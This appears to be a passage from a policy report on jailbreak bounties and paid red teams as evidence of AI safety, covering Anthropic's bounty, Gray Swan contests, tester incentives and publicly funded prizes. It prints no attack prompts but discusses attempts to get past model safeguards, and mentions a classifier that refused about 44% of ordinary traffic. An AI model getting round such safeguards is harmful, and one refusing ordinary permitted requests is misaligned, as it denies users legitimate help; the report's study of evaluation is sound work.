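A developer may cite an unclaimed prize as evidence that its model is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people tried to claim it. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each 100-hour attempt has a 5% chance of finding it. After five attempts, there is still a 77% chance that nobody has found it, so the unclaimed prize is weak evidence of safety. After 50 attempts, that chance falls to 8%, and the evidence is fairly strong.

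Anthropic's public challenge shows that a short test can be misleading. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. If Anthropic had ended the challenge on the fifth day, it could have reported 100% success.

People who find nothing earn nothing from a bounty, and they rarely write down what they tried. Anthropic partly solved this problem by paying its invited testers $50 for each survey they filled in about their hours. It told them that the payment didn't depend on how many hours they reported. The surveys cost almost $3,000 and made the estimate of 4,720 hours possible. Anthropic later required participants to record how they developed their attacks and how long that took.

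An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence that the safeguard is practical. The version that Anthropic's invited testers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the company's website, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it in that form. Gray Swan's contest gave participants some reason to look for this problem by setting aside $10,000 for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused.

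Testers aim for whatever the rules reward. *Constitutional Classifiers* says that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading system and were often less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. Testers also got paid once an answer contained half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to try for more.

Contests don't measure risk precisely either. In Gray Swan's contest, between 1.5% and 6.5% of conversations with each model ended in a successful attack. But participants chose where to spend their time and earned no extra points for repeating a success on the same model, so these rates don't measure how often a determined criminal would succeed. Seven of the 22 models also remained anonymous at their developers' request, so customers couldn't use the results to compare them.

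### Paying testers by the day

A developer can instead hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and pay for its time. Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that OpenAI has used the security firm SpecterOps to attack its own systems continuously. Gray Swan invites top performers from its public contests to do paid testing. It also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sometimes attack models without safeguards.

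A paid team can do work that no bounty rewards, such as repeating an attack 100 times to measure how often it succeeds, or documenting everything that failed. It also costs more. At $150 an hour, the 4,720 hours spent on Anthropic's first bounty would have cost $708,000, more than seven times what the company paid. The difference would be smaller in practice, because experts should need fewer hours and a bounty's organisers must pay staff to judge the reports.

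However, a paid team, like any evaluator under developer-pays, may soften its findings to keep the client. Most bounty hunters have less future income from the developer to protect. That advantage shrinks when a developer invites the same people back or offers loyalty bonuses, because regulars have more to lose by disputing a decision in public.

Combining a base fee with a prize could attract experts while still rewarding them for finding a flaw. If the expert in the earlier example received $10,000 for 100 hours plus a 30% chance of a $25,000 prize, the expected pay would be $17,500 for time worth $15,000. In return for the base fee, the developer could require a full report even if the expert found nothing.

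### Bounties paid by someone else

A government or a pooled fund could pay the bounty, set the scope and judge the claims. The British institute did part of this for Gray Swan's 2025 contest by helping to pay for it and ruling on appeals. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes proposed safety bounties that would also reward people for finding abilities a developer's own tests had missed. A third party could use such a bounty to check other evaluators' work, for example by paying $100,000 to anyone who showed that a released model had a dangerous ability its official assessment had ruled out.

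In the simple model of an evaluator's incentives, this would raise *q*, the chance of discovery. It would also help expose tests that were too easy. If seven developers each released four models a year and the fund paid at most one prize per model, the prizes would cost no more than $2.8 million a year, plus the cost of judging claims.

The fund would still need the developers' cooperation or a change in the law, because it couldn't stop a developer from closing participants' accounts or suing them for trying to get past its safeguards. Lawmakers could protect people who follow the fund's rules, report flaws privately and give the developer time to fix them before publication. The fund would have to vet participants who test models on biology and keep some findings secret, but it could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the claims it accepted and rejected.
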